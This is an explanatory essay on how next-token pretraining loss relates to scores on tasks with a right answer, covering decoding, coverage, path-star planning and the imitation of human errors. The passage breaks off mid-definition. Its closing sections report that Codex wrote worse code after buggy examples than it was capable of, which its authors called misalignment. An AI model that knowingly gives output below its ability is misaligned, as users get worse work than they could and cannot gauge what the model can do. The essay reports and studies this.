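# Plausible text and correct answers: how language model pretraining relates to performance on objectively scored tasks

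## What does pretraining reward, and what does a task score reward?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous collection of human-written text. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to raise the probability it assigns to the actual continuation of each passage. The result is called a base model. Most publicly available systems have also gone through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, whether on sample answers or on scores.

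Most users care whether a model's answer is right, its program runs or it wins the game, rather than how well it predicts web pages. Base models are fairly good at such tasks even though pretraining doesn't grade their answers, but they also fail at some of them in odd ways. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an "objective mismatch", because capturing the statistics of language does not necessarily line up with what a user wants later. The paper is partly concerned with goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as humour. Tasks with a right answer are easier to analyse because we can write down both objectives and compare them.

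### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The sequence probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The pretraining objective is to assign high probability to the next token of existing text, given the tokens before it. The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

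$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative log probability of the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one at 0.01 costs 4.61.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has for each token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Perplexity would be 1 if the model predicted every token with certainty, but no model achieves this on ordinary text, because such text is not fully predictable. The expected loss is the sum of the text's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and the Kullback–Leibler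 divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

A model therefore does best by matching the frequencies exactly. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, does not have it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster scored only on accuracy does equally well by reporting 0.51 or 0.99, whereas under the logarithmic loss only 0.7 is best.

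Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies of text. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes that high probability means typical, and that "no term in its objective refers to the world". Plausibility here means this typicality, or how likely a text is as a continuation, given the text a model trained on. A plausible sentence may well be true, since much of what people write is true. Where it is, a better predictor will tend to give the truth more probability, but truth affects the loss only through what people wrote.

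### From probabilities to an answer

To produce an answer, a language model repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token, and a rule called the decoding method picks one to append to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature, $\tau$, adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and above 1 they become more even. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Changing the decoding method or temperature doesn't change the model's parameters.

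The best decoding rule depends on the task. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue passages from the web. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text repeated the same phrase. When they sampled from the full distribution, the text was incoherent. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens in the tail of the distribution, which together come up often enough to derail a passage. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

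Open-ended prose has many good continuations, but a problem with one right answer may favor greedy decoding over sampling. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports results for Microsoft's Phi-4 at a range of temperatures in a round-trip test on nested expressions. Changing only the decoding rule cut accuracy by more than half, from 35.7% under greedy decoding to 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy on the most deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on shallow ones stayed between 53% and 63% at every setting.

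Some task scores allow several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public code. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one, and the wrong ones don't lower the score. On one problem, a single sample from the largest Codex model passed with probability 0.005. At that rate, a hundred independent samples would include a correct program about 39% of the time.

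### Scores that disregard style

Chen and colleagues could count passes because they had an objective criterion, which is a rule that decides success without regard to style. Their 164 programming problems came with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on given inputs and check the outputs against the correct ones. An elegant program still fails if it crashes. For a sum or a quiz question, the rule may be an exact match with a stored answer, and in chess it is the result of the game.

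Similarity to a known correct answer is also an unreliable measure of correctness. The Codex study scored programs with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, and found that the scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily, with broken programs often scoring higher. One wrong character can break a program while barely changing the overlap, and a working program can share few words with the reference. BLEU and plausibility are different quantities, but both can fail in this way because both measure a text's resemblance to other text.

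### One sentence in a hundred pages

An invented example shows how much the pretraining score and the task score can differ. Suppose the training text contains exactly 100 pages with the words "The capital of Australia is". The next word is Canberra on 30 of them and Sydney on 70, and nothing earlier on the pages helps to tell which. Each city counts as one token. The task is scored on geographical fact, so Canberra is the correct answer.

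The ideal predictor gives Canberra 0.3 and Sydney 0.7. Its loss on that word is $-(0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.7 \ln 0.7) = 0.61$ nats, and no other assignment of probabilities does better. Set some rivals beside it:

| Probability of Canberra | Loss on the next word (nats) | Right when sampled | Right under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (ideal predictor) | 0.61 | 30% | never |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | 51% | always |
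| 0.99 | 3.23 | 99% | always |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 1% | never |

The model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 is nearly always right, but it has by far the highest loss in the table, more than five times the minimum. Even a model that is sure the answer is Sydney predicts these pages better. Further pretraining on them would push the probability of Canberra back towards 0.3 and make the model wrong more often, because a good predictor of mistaken text reproduces the mistakes.

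In the row at 0.51, the loss is only 0.09 nats above the ideal, but the score under greedy decoding rises from zero to perfect. Small differences in loss can therefore go with very large differences in task score, and in this case the higher loss goes with the higher score.

A score of zero also doesn't show that the ideal predictor has failed to learn the fact, since it still gives Canberra a probability of 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about 0.16, and raising it to 2 increases it to about 0.40, but with two candidates no temperature can raise the less likely one above 0.5. Ten independent samples at temperature 1 would include Canberra at least once 97% of the time, so the same probabilities that score 0 under greedy decoding give a pass@10 of 0.97, although someone who already knows the answer must then pick it out of the samples.

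### Few tokens decide a task

The Canberra figures are for a single word, but the pretraining loss is an average over every token in the text. If that word appears on a page of 1,000 tokens, the gap between the ideal predictor and the model that is nearly always right shrinks from 2.62 nats to 0.0026 in the page's average loss. The rest of the average depends on the other 999 tokens, where the model is predicting things like spelling, grammar and the navigation menu.

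Whether an answer to a hard problem is correct can also depend heavily on a few tokens. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) analyzes one solution to a competition mathematics problem written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. After each token, the Phi-4 team sampled 529 completions and counted how many reached the right answer. At the start, 31% did. A few tokens changed that share by 20 percentage points or more. One was "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, while the most likely word, "product", had 0.66. Sampling the less likely word turned a possible failure into a likely success. Many other tokens in the solution were much less probable than "negative" but had no such effect. A token's contribution to the pretraining loss depends only on its probability, regardless of how much it affects the final answer.

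In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, wrote while solving competition problems. At about half the positions the next token was almost certain (entropy below 0.01 nats), and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672 nats. The uncertain positions tended to hold words such as "suppose", "however" and "since", which can change the direction of an argument. Lowering the temperature at these positions hurt accuracy far more than lowering it everywhere else. Qwen3-8B had been through post-training, so the pattern may not come from pretraining. In a related Qwen model, however, more than 86% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after training on task scores.

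Averaging the loss can completely hide an error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a toy task, copying a string of bits. If a model copies a string of zeros with certainty at any length, changing the last bit of a long enough string to a one hardly alters the model's internal computation, so the model still writes all zeros. The copy fails an exact-match test, but the average loss goes to zero as the string grows, because its one large term is divided by the string's length. The proof covers most transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and the researchers saw the same trend, with some noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof shows that such inputs must exist, but not how often they would occur in practice.

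### Prompts unlike the training text

The same researchers trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to report whether each held an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of those lengths, the log of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the task score. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the saved copy with the best score had one of the worst perplexities. One small model on one artificial task cannot settle how language models behave, but the reason the relationship did not hold on longer strings is general. A loss is measured on a particular distribution of text and weights each prompt by how often it occurs there, so a prompt that never occurs has no effect on the loss.

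Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this by training a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then prompted it with strings that break the pattern, such as "abaa". No such string occurs in training, so a model could continue it in any way and still have a perfect loss. The model still evened out the a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, one given helpful extra training on such prompts and one given misleading extra training, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently from the first. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of the network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

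In real web text, unlike in this idealized case, hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero, but this weakens the argument less than one might think. The same paper proves, in a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, that the divergence between two predictors can be arbitrarily small even though only one of them can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Unusual exam questions are likewise rare in web text, so a low average loss over the whole web only weakly constrains what a model predicts after them.

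### Four questions behind one score

A benchmark measures whether an answer is right. A wrong answer may come from any of four failures, and each needs a different test.

1. Did the model learn the skill? This is task competence, the ability to meet the criterion whether or not a given prompt brings it out. If no training page had ever linked Canberra with being a capital, better wording or more samples would get little beyond lucky guesses.
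2. Does the prompt call for it? Suppose that in the answer keys of geography exams Canberra follows 99 times in 100. The ideal predictor then gives it 0.99 after a prompt laid out like an answer key and 0.3 after the bare sentence, with no change to a single parameter.
3. Does decoding bring it out? At 0.3, greedy decoding never produces Canberra, one sample does so three times in ten, and ten samples almost always include it.
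4. Does the grader notice? An exact-match rule that expects "Canberra" may reject "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". Unit tests can err in the other direction: the Codex problems had 7.7 tests each on average, and a program can pass all of them and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried.

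## Why does predicting text teach tasks, and when does it fail to?

### Text that records solved problems

Much of what people write records completed tasks. The web contains worked sums, programs with their output, answer keys, annotated chess games and proofs. Grammar and common phrasing are enough to predict most words on such pages, but the number after an equals sign depends on the sum. A model that can add will give the right number more probability, and so have a lower loss on that token, than a model that only recognises that a number comes next.

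*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a geometry proof with one token missing. A mathematician can guess from the sentence that the token names a point, but can't tell which one even from the whole paragraph. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. To use invented numbers, if the proof had ten labelled points, a model relying on grammar alone could do no better than give each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats. A model that followed the proof and gave the right point a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01 nats. The essay concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

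This is a good argument that having a skill lowers the loss. It doesn't establish how low the loss must be before a model has the skill, or whether training will produce the skill at all.

### A guarantee for classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, worked out how low the loss must be for one kind of task, sorting texts into classes. For example, a film review can be classified by appending "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. A more general method gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for words like "good" and negative for words like "boring", then multiplies each word's probability by its weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

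Their theorem uses four quantities:

- $\tau$ is the classification loss that the best weights achieve when applied to the true next-word frequencies. It is small if the task really can be recast as completing a sentence.
- $B$ is the largest weight allowed. The weights have to be large when the telling words are rare.
- $\gamma$ measures the overlap with the pretraining text, where every input must be at least $\gamma$ times as common as it is in the task.
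- $\epsilon$ is the gap between the model's expected cross-entropy and the lowest possible value.

The classification loss using the model's own probabilities is then at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The proof compares the weighted total under the model's probabilities with the total under the true ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference on any input is at most $2B^2$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on that input. Averaged over the pretraining text, this divergence is the excess loss, $\epsilon$. In the worst case, all of the excess loss falls on the task's inputs, so the average divergence on them is $\epsilon/\gamma$. Taking the square root gives a bound on the difference itself.

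The guarantee is weak at realistic values. Suppose the telling words have about a tenth of the probability, so that $B$ is around 10, and the task's inputs make up a thousandth of the text. The second term then stays below 0.1 only if the model is within $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats of perfect prediction. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version in which $\gamma$ can be larger, and close to 1 if the model's errors are spread like random noise. The model then has to be within $5 \times 10^{-5}$ nats. If the task includes a prompt that never occurs in the pretraining text, the original $\gamma$ is zero and that bound guarantees nothing. Reizinger and colleagues exploited the same gap with their impossible strings.

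The assumption about completing sentences held up better. Saunshi and colleagues classified film-review sentences with 82.6% accuracy by fitting weights to a small GPT-2's next-word probabilities for 30 or fewer relevant words. Adding a task-specific prompt raised accuracy to 85.4%. Using random combinations of all the word probabilities gave only 67.5%, while fine-tuning the whole network without the prompt gave 91.4%. The probabilities of relevant next words therefore contain much of the information the task needs. But each label depends on a single next-word distribution, while a program may need hundreds of suitable tokens in a row.

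### Will a correct answer turn up?

For long answers, a more modest question is whether a correct answer is probable enough to turn up in a reasonable number of samples. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest task score. If each response to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, the method fails on that prompt with probability $(1-p)^N$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives the overall failure rate as the average of this probability over prompts.

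That makes the hardest prompts matter most. A model that is right half the time on each of two prompts averages 50% with a single sample, and so does a model that is right 99.9% of the time on one prompt and 0.1% on the other. With 100 samples per prompt, the first model almost never fails on either, but the second still fails on its harder prompt 90% of the time.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with what they call the coverage profile. Write $\pi$ for the distribution of responses in the training data and $\hat\pi$ for the model's. Then

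$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

To compute the coverage profile, one would draw a prompt $x$, draw a response $y$ from the data, and divide the data's probability for that response by the model's. The profile is the share of draws for which this ratio is at least N. For example, if the data give a response a probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 100. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because the profile measures how often coverage fails.

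The same definition works with an ideal solver of the task in place of the data. If the model underweights only a few of the solver's responses by a factor of M or more, somewhat more than M samples will usually include a response as good as the solver's. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that with $2M \ln(1/\delta)$ samples, Best-of-N falls short of the solver by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \delta$, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half. For M = 100 and $\delta$ = 0.01, that means about 920 samples.

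Good coverage is also necessary, in the sense that for any model with bad coverage there is a task on which best-of-N does poorly. Such a task rewards only the responses that the model is at least 2N times less likely to give than the solver is. If the solver gives one of these responses with probability $c$, the model gives one with probability at most $c/(2N)$ on each draw, and so at most $c/2$ over N draws. Best-of-N therefore earns at most half of the solver's reward.

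None of this helps if the training text contains no good answers, and the paper assumes that it contains some. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a failure rate of $\epsilon$ measured against the data can be as high as $10\epsilon$ on the task.

### The trouble with long answers

Cross-entropy does give some control over coverage. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio $\ln(\pi/\hat\pi)$, and the coverage profile is the share of responses for which that log ratio is at least $\ln N$. A low average limits how often large values can occur:

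$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

The divergence here is for the whole response, so it adds up over tokens. If it is 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token response has a divergence of 0.5 nats, and at N = 1,000 the bound is 0.5/5.9, or about 8%. A 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and the bound becomes 169%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 10% would take about $7 \times 10^{43}$ samples. Yet repeated sampling works in practice on long answers, so the bound must leave out some relevant factor.

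Suppose an outcome has a true rate of 1% and the training data are 50 independent samples. With probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, the outcome never appears in the data, and the model that best fits them gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the outcome does happen and its log ratio is infinite. But coverage fails on only 1% of the probability mass, however large N is, because the model slightly overweights the other 99%.

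But if that rare outcome is the only one the task rewards, the model will never succeed, even though it covers the data very well. The conversion from data to task allows for this. When only 1% of the answers in the data are correct, it multiplies the 1% failure rate by 100, which gives a failure rate of 100% on the task.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the coin example is typical. Whenever a model gives a training response N times too little probability, it loses $\ln N$ of log likelihood on that example, compared with the true distribution. A model that did this to many examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so it couldn't be the best fit. As the number of examples grows, the best-fitting model's coverage failures become rarer, and the bound on them doesn't explicitly depend on response length. For one family of large, flexible models, the bound depends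 on roughly how many tokens remain uncertain given the preceding text, so it is smaller if most tokens are as predictable as the Qwen3 measurements suggest.

The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly, and that training finds the best fit. In the simplified models that Chen, Huang and colleagues analyse, plain gradient descent can reintroduce the dependence on length, but rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes it.

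### A lower loss with worse coverage

They also built a task on which loss and coverage diverge. A small transformer had to find a route through a graph with eight layers between the start and the end, and each graph had four valid routes. The training data always showed one of these routes, chosen by a rule based on whether node labels were odd or even. The rule was reversed for 10% of the graphs. The prompt determined which version applied, but working that out required a calculation too hard for the model to learn.

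The model was first pretrained on an equal mixture of both versions and a third kind of graph with randomly chosen routes. The KL divergence fell throughout 50,000 further steps on the 90/10 mixture, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model fit the majority more closely at the expense of the minority rule. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did, and the saved copy with the lowest divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling.

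A simplified example shows why. Suppose the model has narrowed the choice to two routes but can't tell which rule applies, and the first route is right 90% of the time. Giving the routes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produces the lowest average loss, 0.33 nats, while an even split produces 0.69. With one sample, the lower-loss model is right 82% of the time and the even-split model 50%. With five samples, the lower-loss model gets at least one right answer 94% of the time and the even-split model 97%, because the lower-loss model usually misses the less likely route.

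A second experiment varied the number of layers in the graphs from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to that number, but coverage did not change. Most of the graphs were easy, and a small share that the model never learned accounted for much of the divergence. Both tasks are artificial and designed to produce these effects, so they show that the loss can be misleading, but not how often this happens on real text.

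The coverage profile is hard to check outside such tasks, because nobody knows the true probability of a web page. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k with a large k instead. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the principle more directly by rewarding models only when they produced a particular quotation. Models that initially assigned the quotation too little probability did not learn it at all.

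### The first step of a path

The argument so far has assumed that training finds any skill that would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, constructed an easy task on which this assumption fails.

The task uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write out the path between them. Here is a small example with six edges:

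2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 5→2. Start: 7. Goal: 8.

The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. Looking forward from 7, a model has no basis for choosing between 3 and 5. Looking backward from 8, there is no choice to make, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2 and only 7 leads to 5. A model that traces the path backward before writing anything will always get it right.

Pretraining and most fine-tuning use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own output. In the example, the model receives the edge list and the correct beginning "7, 5", so it can predict the 2 just by finding the edge that starts at 5. It can predict the 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from its trainer.

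The lookup is easy to learn, and once a model has learned it, almost no loss remains on the tokens after the first step. Only the first step still requires the backward search. This search is hard to learn from a single token because getting even one link wrong makes it no better than guessing, so the optimiser gets no signal of partial progress. If each of five links had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

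They trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they were right about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of paths, which is no better than picking a path at random. A pretrained GPT-2 Large failed in the same way.

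Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most models followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, even when it led away from the goal. When they trained models to write the path backward, so that no step required a search, even models without pretraining could solve the task. The researchers also replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with a dummy symbol, which makes the lookup impossible. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they couldn't even fit the training data.

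Averaging the loss across tokens hides the failure, as it did for Canberra on its page of 1,000 tokens. A model that has learned the lookup perfectly but splits its probability evenly between two five-node paths has a perplexity of only 1.15, yet it is wrong half the time.

### Errors that compound during generation

People often confuse this objection to next-token prediction with an older, better-known one. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong when all earlier tokens are right, a response of $L$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^L$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 0.866.

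Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument assumes an accurate next-token predictor and concerns errors that arise when the model continues from its own output. A program that checks the steps and backtracks after a mistake could in principle correct these errors. On the path-star graph, the model makes its mistake at the first step, before errors can accumulate, because of how it was trained.

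The formula also counts any departure from one particular text as a failure, which is appropriate for the path-star graph because only one answer is right. But most programming problems have many correct solutions, and the Phi-4 analysis found that few tokens in a mathematical solution greatly change its chance of success. For such tasks, 0.866 is the chance of writing something different, and the chance of being wrong may be far lower.

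Bachmann and Nagarajan also say that no checking program could recover a plan from a model that never learned to make one. This seems too strong for their own task. A model that picks evenly among five paths will include the right one in 20 samples about 99% of the time, so its coverage is good, and checking a path is trivial. But a model that guesses evenly at 20 two-way choices in a row would get them all right only about one time in a million, so their worry is better founded for tasks that need many separate decisions.

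### Is next-token training to blame?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, accepts the result and disputes the diagnosis. The original task proved unlearnable even on graphs with nine nodes. Small changes to the training examples then made it learnable on small graphs, with the same type of model and ordinary next-token training. Each of the following was enough:

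- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training;
- naming any node on the path as the target, and not always the last one;
- mixing graphs of different sizes;
- training on certain branching trees and then testing on path-star graphs.

Varying the target and mixing sizes both leave the Clever Hans lookup available, so the lookup can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they supply easier versions of the same problem. Training on a target one link away teaches the model a single backward lookup, and training on a target two links away can build on it. The original training set lacks these easier versions because it has only full-length problems.

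Frydenlund also questions whether the task is about planning. In one variant, the model first had to write each path's first node next to its last node. Only 4 of 80 training runs went on to solve the task. The models could identify the first and last nodes but couldn't match them up, even though matching them requires only following edges, without making any choices. He takes this as a sign that reconstructing the path is the hard part.

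If Frydenlund is right, the failure should matter less for pretraining than Bachmann and Nagarajan feared. They suggested, but did not test, that training on novels might cause the same failure, since an author decides on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. Web text has short and long versions of most kinds of problem, so it is more like Frydenlund's mixed training sets than like 200,000 graphs of one shape. But all his fixes stopped working as the graphs grew, and he has no explanation for why the easier versions are necessary.

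Other researchers have changed the objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once from the same preceding text, then had them write one token at a time as usual. On graphs with two five-node paths, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while training with one extra predicted token reached 100% with half a million examples. The extra prediction can't rely on the next node, because the model doesn't have it yet. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this training leads the first layer to find the goal and the second to find the node before it, which is the backward search.

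They then tried trees that branch at every step, where the lookup is useless. Ordinary next-token training now improved with more data, though multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Its gains on other puzzles were uneven. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number using given numbers and arithmetic operations, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven predicted tokens. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

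Multi-token prediction sometimes fails even on the path-star task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five paths of length five, and only a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved every test graph. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) adds special tokens that predict further ahead and reports success with GPT-2 Large on several graph sizes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the training objective unchanged and inserts a later stretch of the path into the training text before the path itself.

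These results are hard to rank because the training data differ. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some earlier work, including *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025), generated new graphs for every batch. The method from that paper did worse with the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs. A claim that an objective "solves" the path-star task therefore means little without the graph size and the number of examples.

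There is less evidence about planning in ordinary language. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity while it wrote out its reasoning. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy fell after that. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. This fits the idea that models trained on text plan a little way ahead, but they might also hold plans in a form this kind of test can't detect.

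### People at the same game

Prediction and task skill seem to be different abilities. People wrote the text that models are trained on and can do the tasks in it, but they predict it less accurately than even a small language model does. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, revealing the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants' average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every participant. Practice didn't help much, and the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

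Part of the gap comes from the format, because people aren't used to text cut into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second game, 54 people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and the researchers used their answers to estimate human perplexity. People again did worse than small models, though some found the scoring hard to follow, and people are generally poor at giving exact probabilities.

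Even with those allowances, the people were much better writers than GPT-2 but worse predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that this is because a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every continuation that some author might have chosen, and many of the clues to that choice have nothing to do with whether the text makes sense. Because the study compares people with models, it doesn't show whether models with lower loss also score better on tasks.

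## When does a good predictor repeat human mistakes?

### The argument about GPT-3

A predictor that assigns probability to every continuation an author might have written also assigns some to wrong ones. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, several people writing online argued that this made the model look less able than it was. If a prompt contains spelling mistakes, the most likely continuation contains more of them, so the model should misspell words that it can spell correctly in other contexts. They worried that the same thing happens with reasoning or programming, where it is much harder to tell whether a poor answer shows a lack of ability or imitates a human mistake.

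*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nost, 2021) argues that GPT-3 learned from people of every degree of ignorance, so much of its task is to infer which mistakes the current writer would make and reproduce them. Food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to show what it can do, but the post argues that a prompt gives a language model no such reason, so prompting tends to underestimate what the model knows how to do.

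The evidence in the post was indirect. With 10 to 100 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was far more able than its prompted answers showed, or its extra parameters had added very little, and in July 2021 nost wrote that nobody knew which. In a note added in November, nost acknowledged that a tuning method published that March had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so at least part of the shortfall came from the prompting. The post also wrongly predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning, but the point about prompts doesn't depend on that prediction.

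Some people objected to describing GPT-3 as "hiding" its ability, because its training rewards prediction and correctly predicting a misspelling counts as a success. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also produced a useful test, asking whether a better predictor would fix the failure. If it would, the model lacks an ability, and more pretraining may supply it. If a perfect predictor would still write the bad continuation, fixing the failure requires a different prompt or a different kind of training.

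### What three bad examples tell a predictor

Suppose 80% of code files come from careful programmers, who get each function right 90% of the time, and 20% come from careless ones, who get each function right 50% of the time. Before you read any of a file, the chance that a given function in it is right is 82%. If the first three functions are all correct, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the author is careful is 96%, and the next function has an 88% chance of being right. If the first three all have bugs, the chance that the author is careless is 97%, and the next function has only a 51% chance of being right.

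No other estimates would predict these files better. A model that learned the estimates perfectly and sampled from them would write far more bugs after buggy code than after clean code, even though its ability to program was intact. A weaker model that couldn't tell a buggy function from a working one would learn nothing about the author and stay at 82%, so after buggy code it may write a better program than the stronger predictor.

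### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues tested for this effect in their 2021 study of Codex. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems from their programming benchmark. The bugs were meant to be common ones, in code that compiles and often runs without an error but gives a wrong answer. For example, one function should list the planets between two given planets. The faulty version works when the first planet is the one nearer the Sun, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus.

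The researchers then had Codex models of several sizes solve 158 problems at temperature 0.2, under three conditions:

- three other problems came first, each with a correct solution;
- three other problems came first, each with a subtly buggy solution;
- no examples came first.

They drew the examples at random from the 30 and never included the problem being tested. In some prompts they also inserted a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

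Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but didn't close the gap. With no examples at all, Codex also did significantly worse than after correct ones. Larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones under every condition, including after buggy examples.

The gap may grow with scale partly because larger models solve more problems to begin with. If buggy examples reduced every model's successes by a fifth, the gap would be 1 percentage point for a model that solves 5% of the problems and 6 points for one that solves 30%, even though both are equally prone to imitation. The result is therefore good evidence that scale didn't remove the problem in these models, but weaker evidence that scale made them more prone to imitate.

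### What "capable" and "misaligned" mean here

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment, meaning roughly that the model can do what the user wants but does something else. They acknowledged it is unclear whether a transformer has intentions, so they proposed conditions for misalignment that an experiment could check.

A model counts as *capable* of a task X if either of these holds:

1. Someone can get it to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by editing the model's internals, or by another technique that draws on latent abilities and doesn't add new ones.
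2. Some other task Y requires X, and the model is capable of Y.

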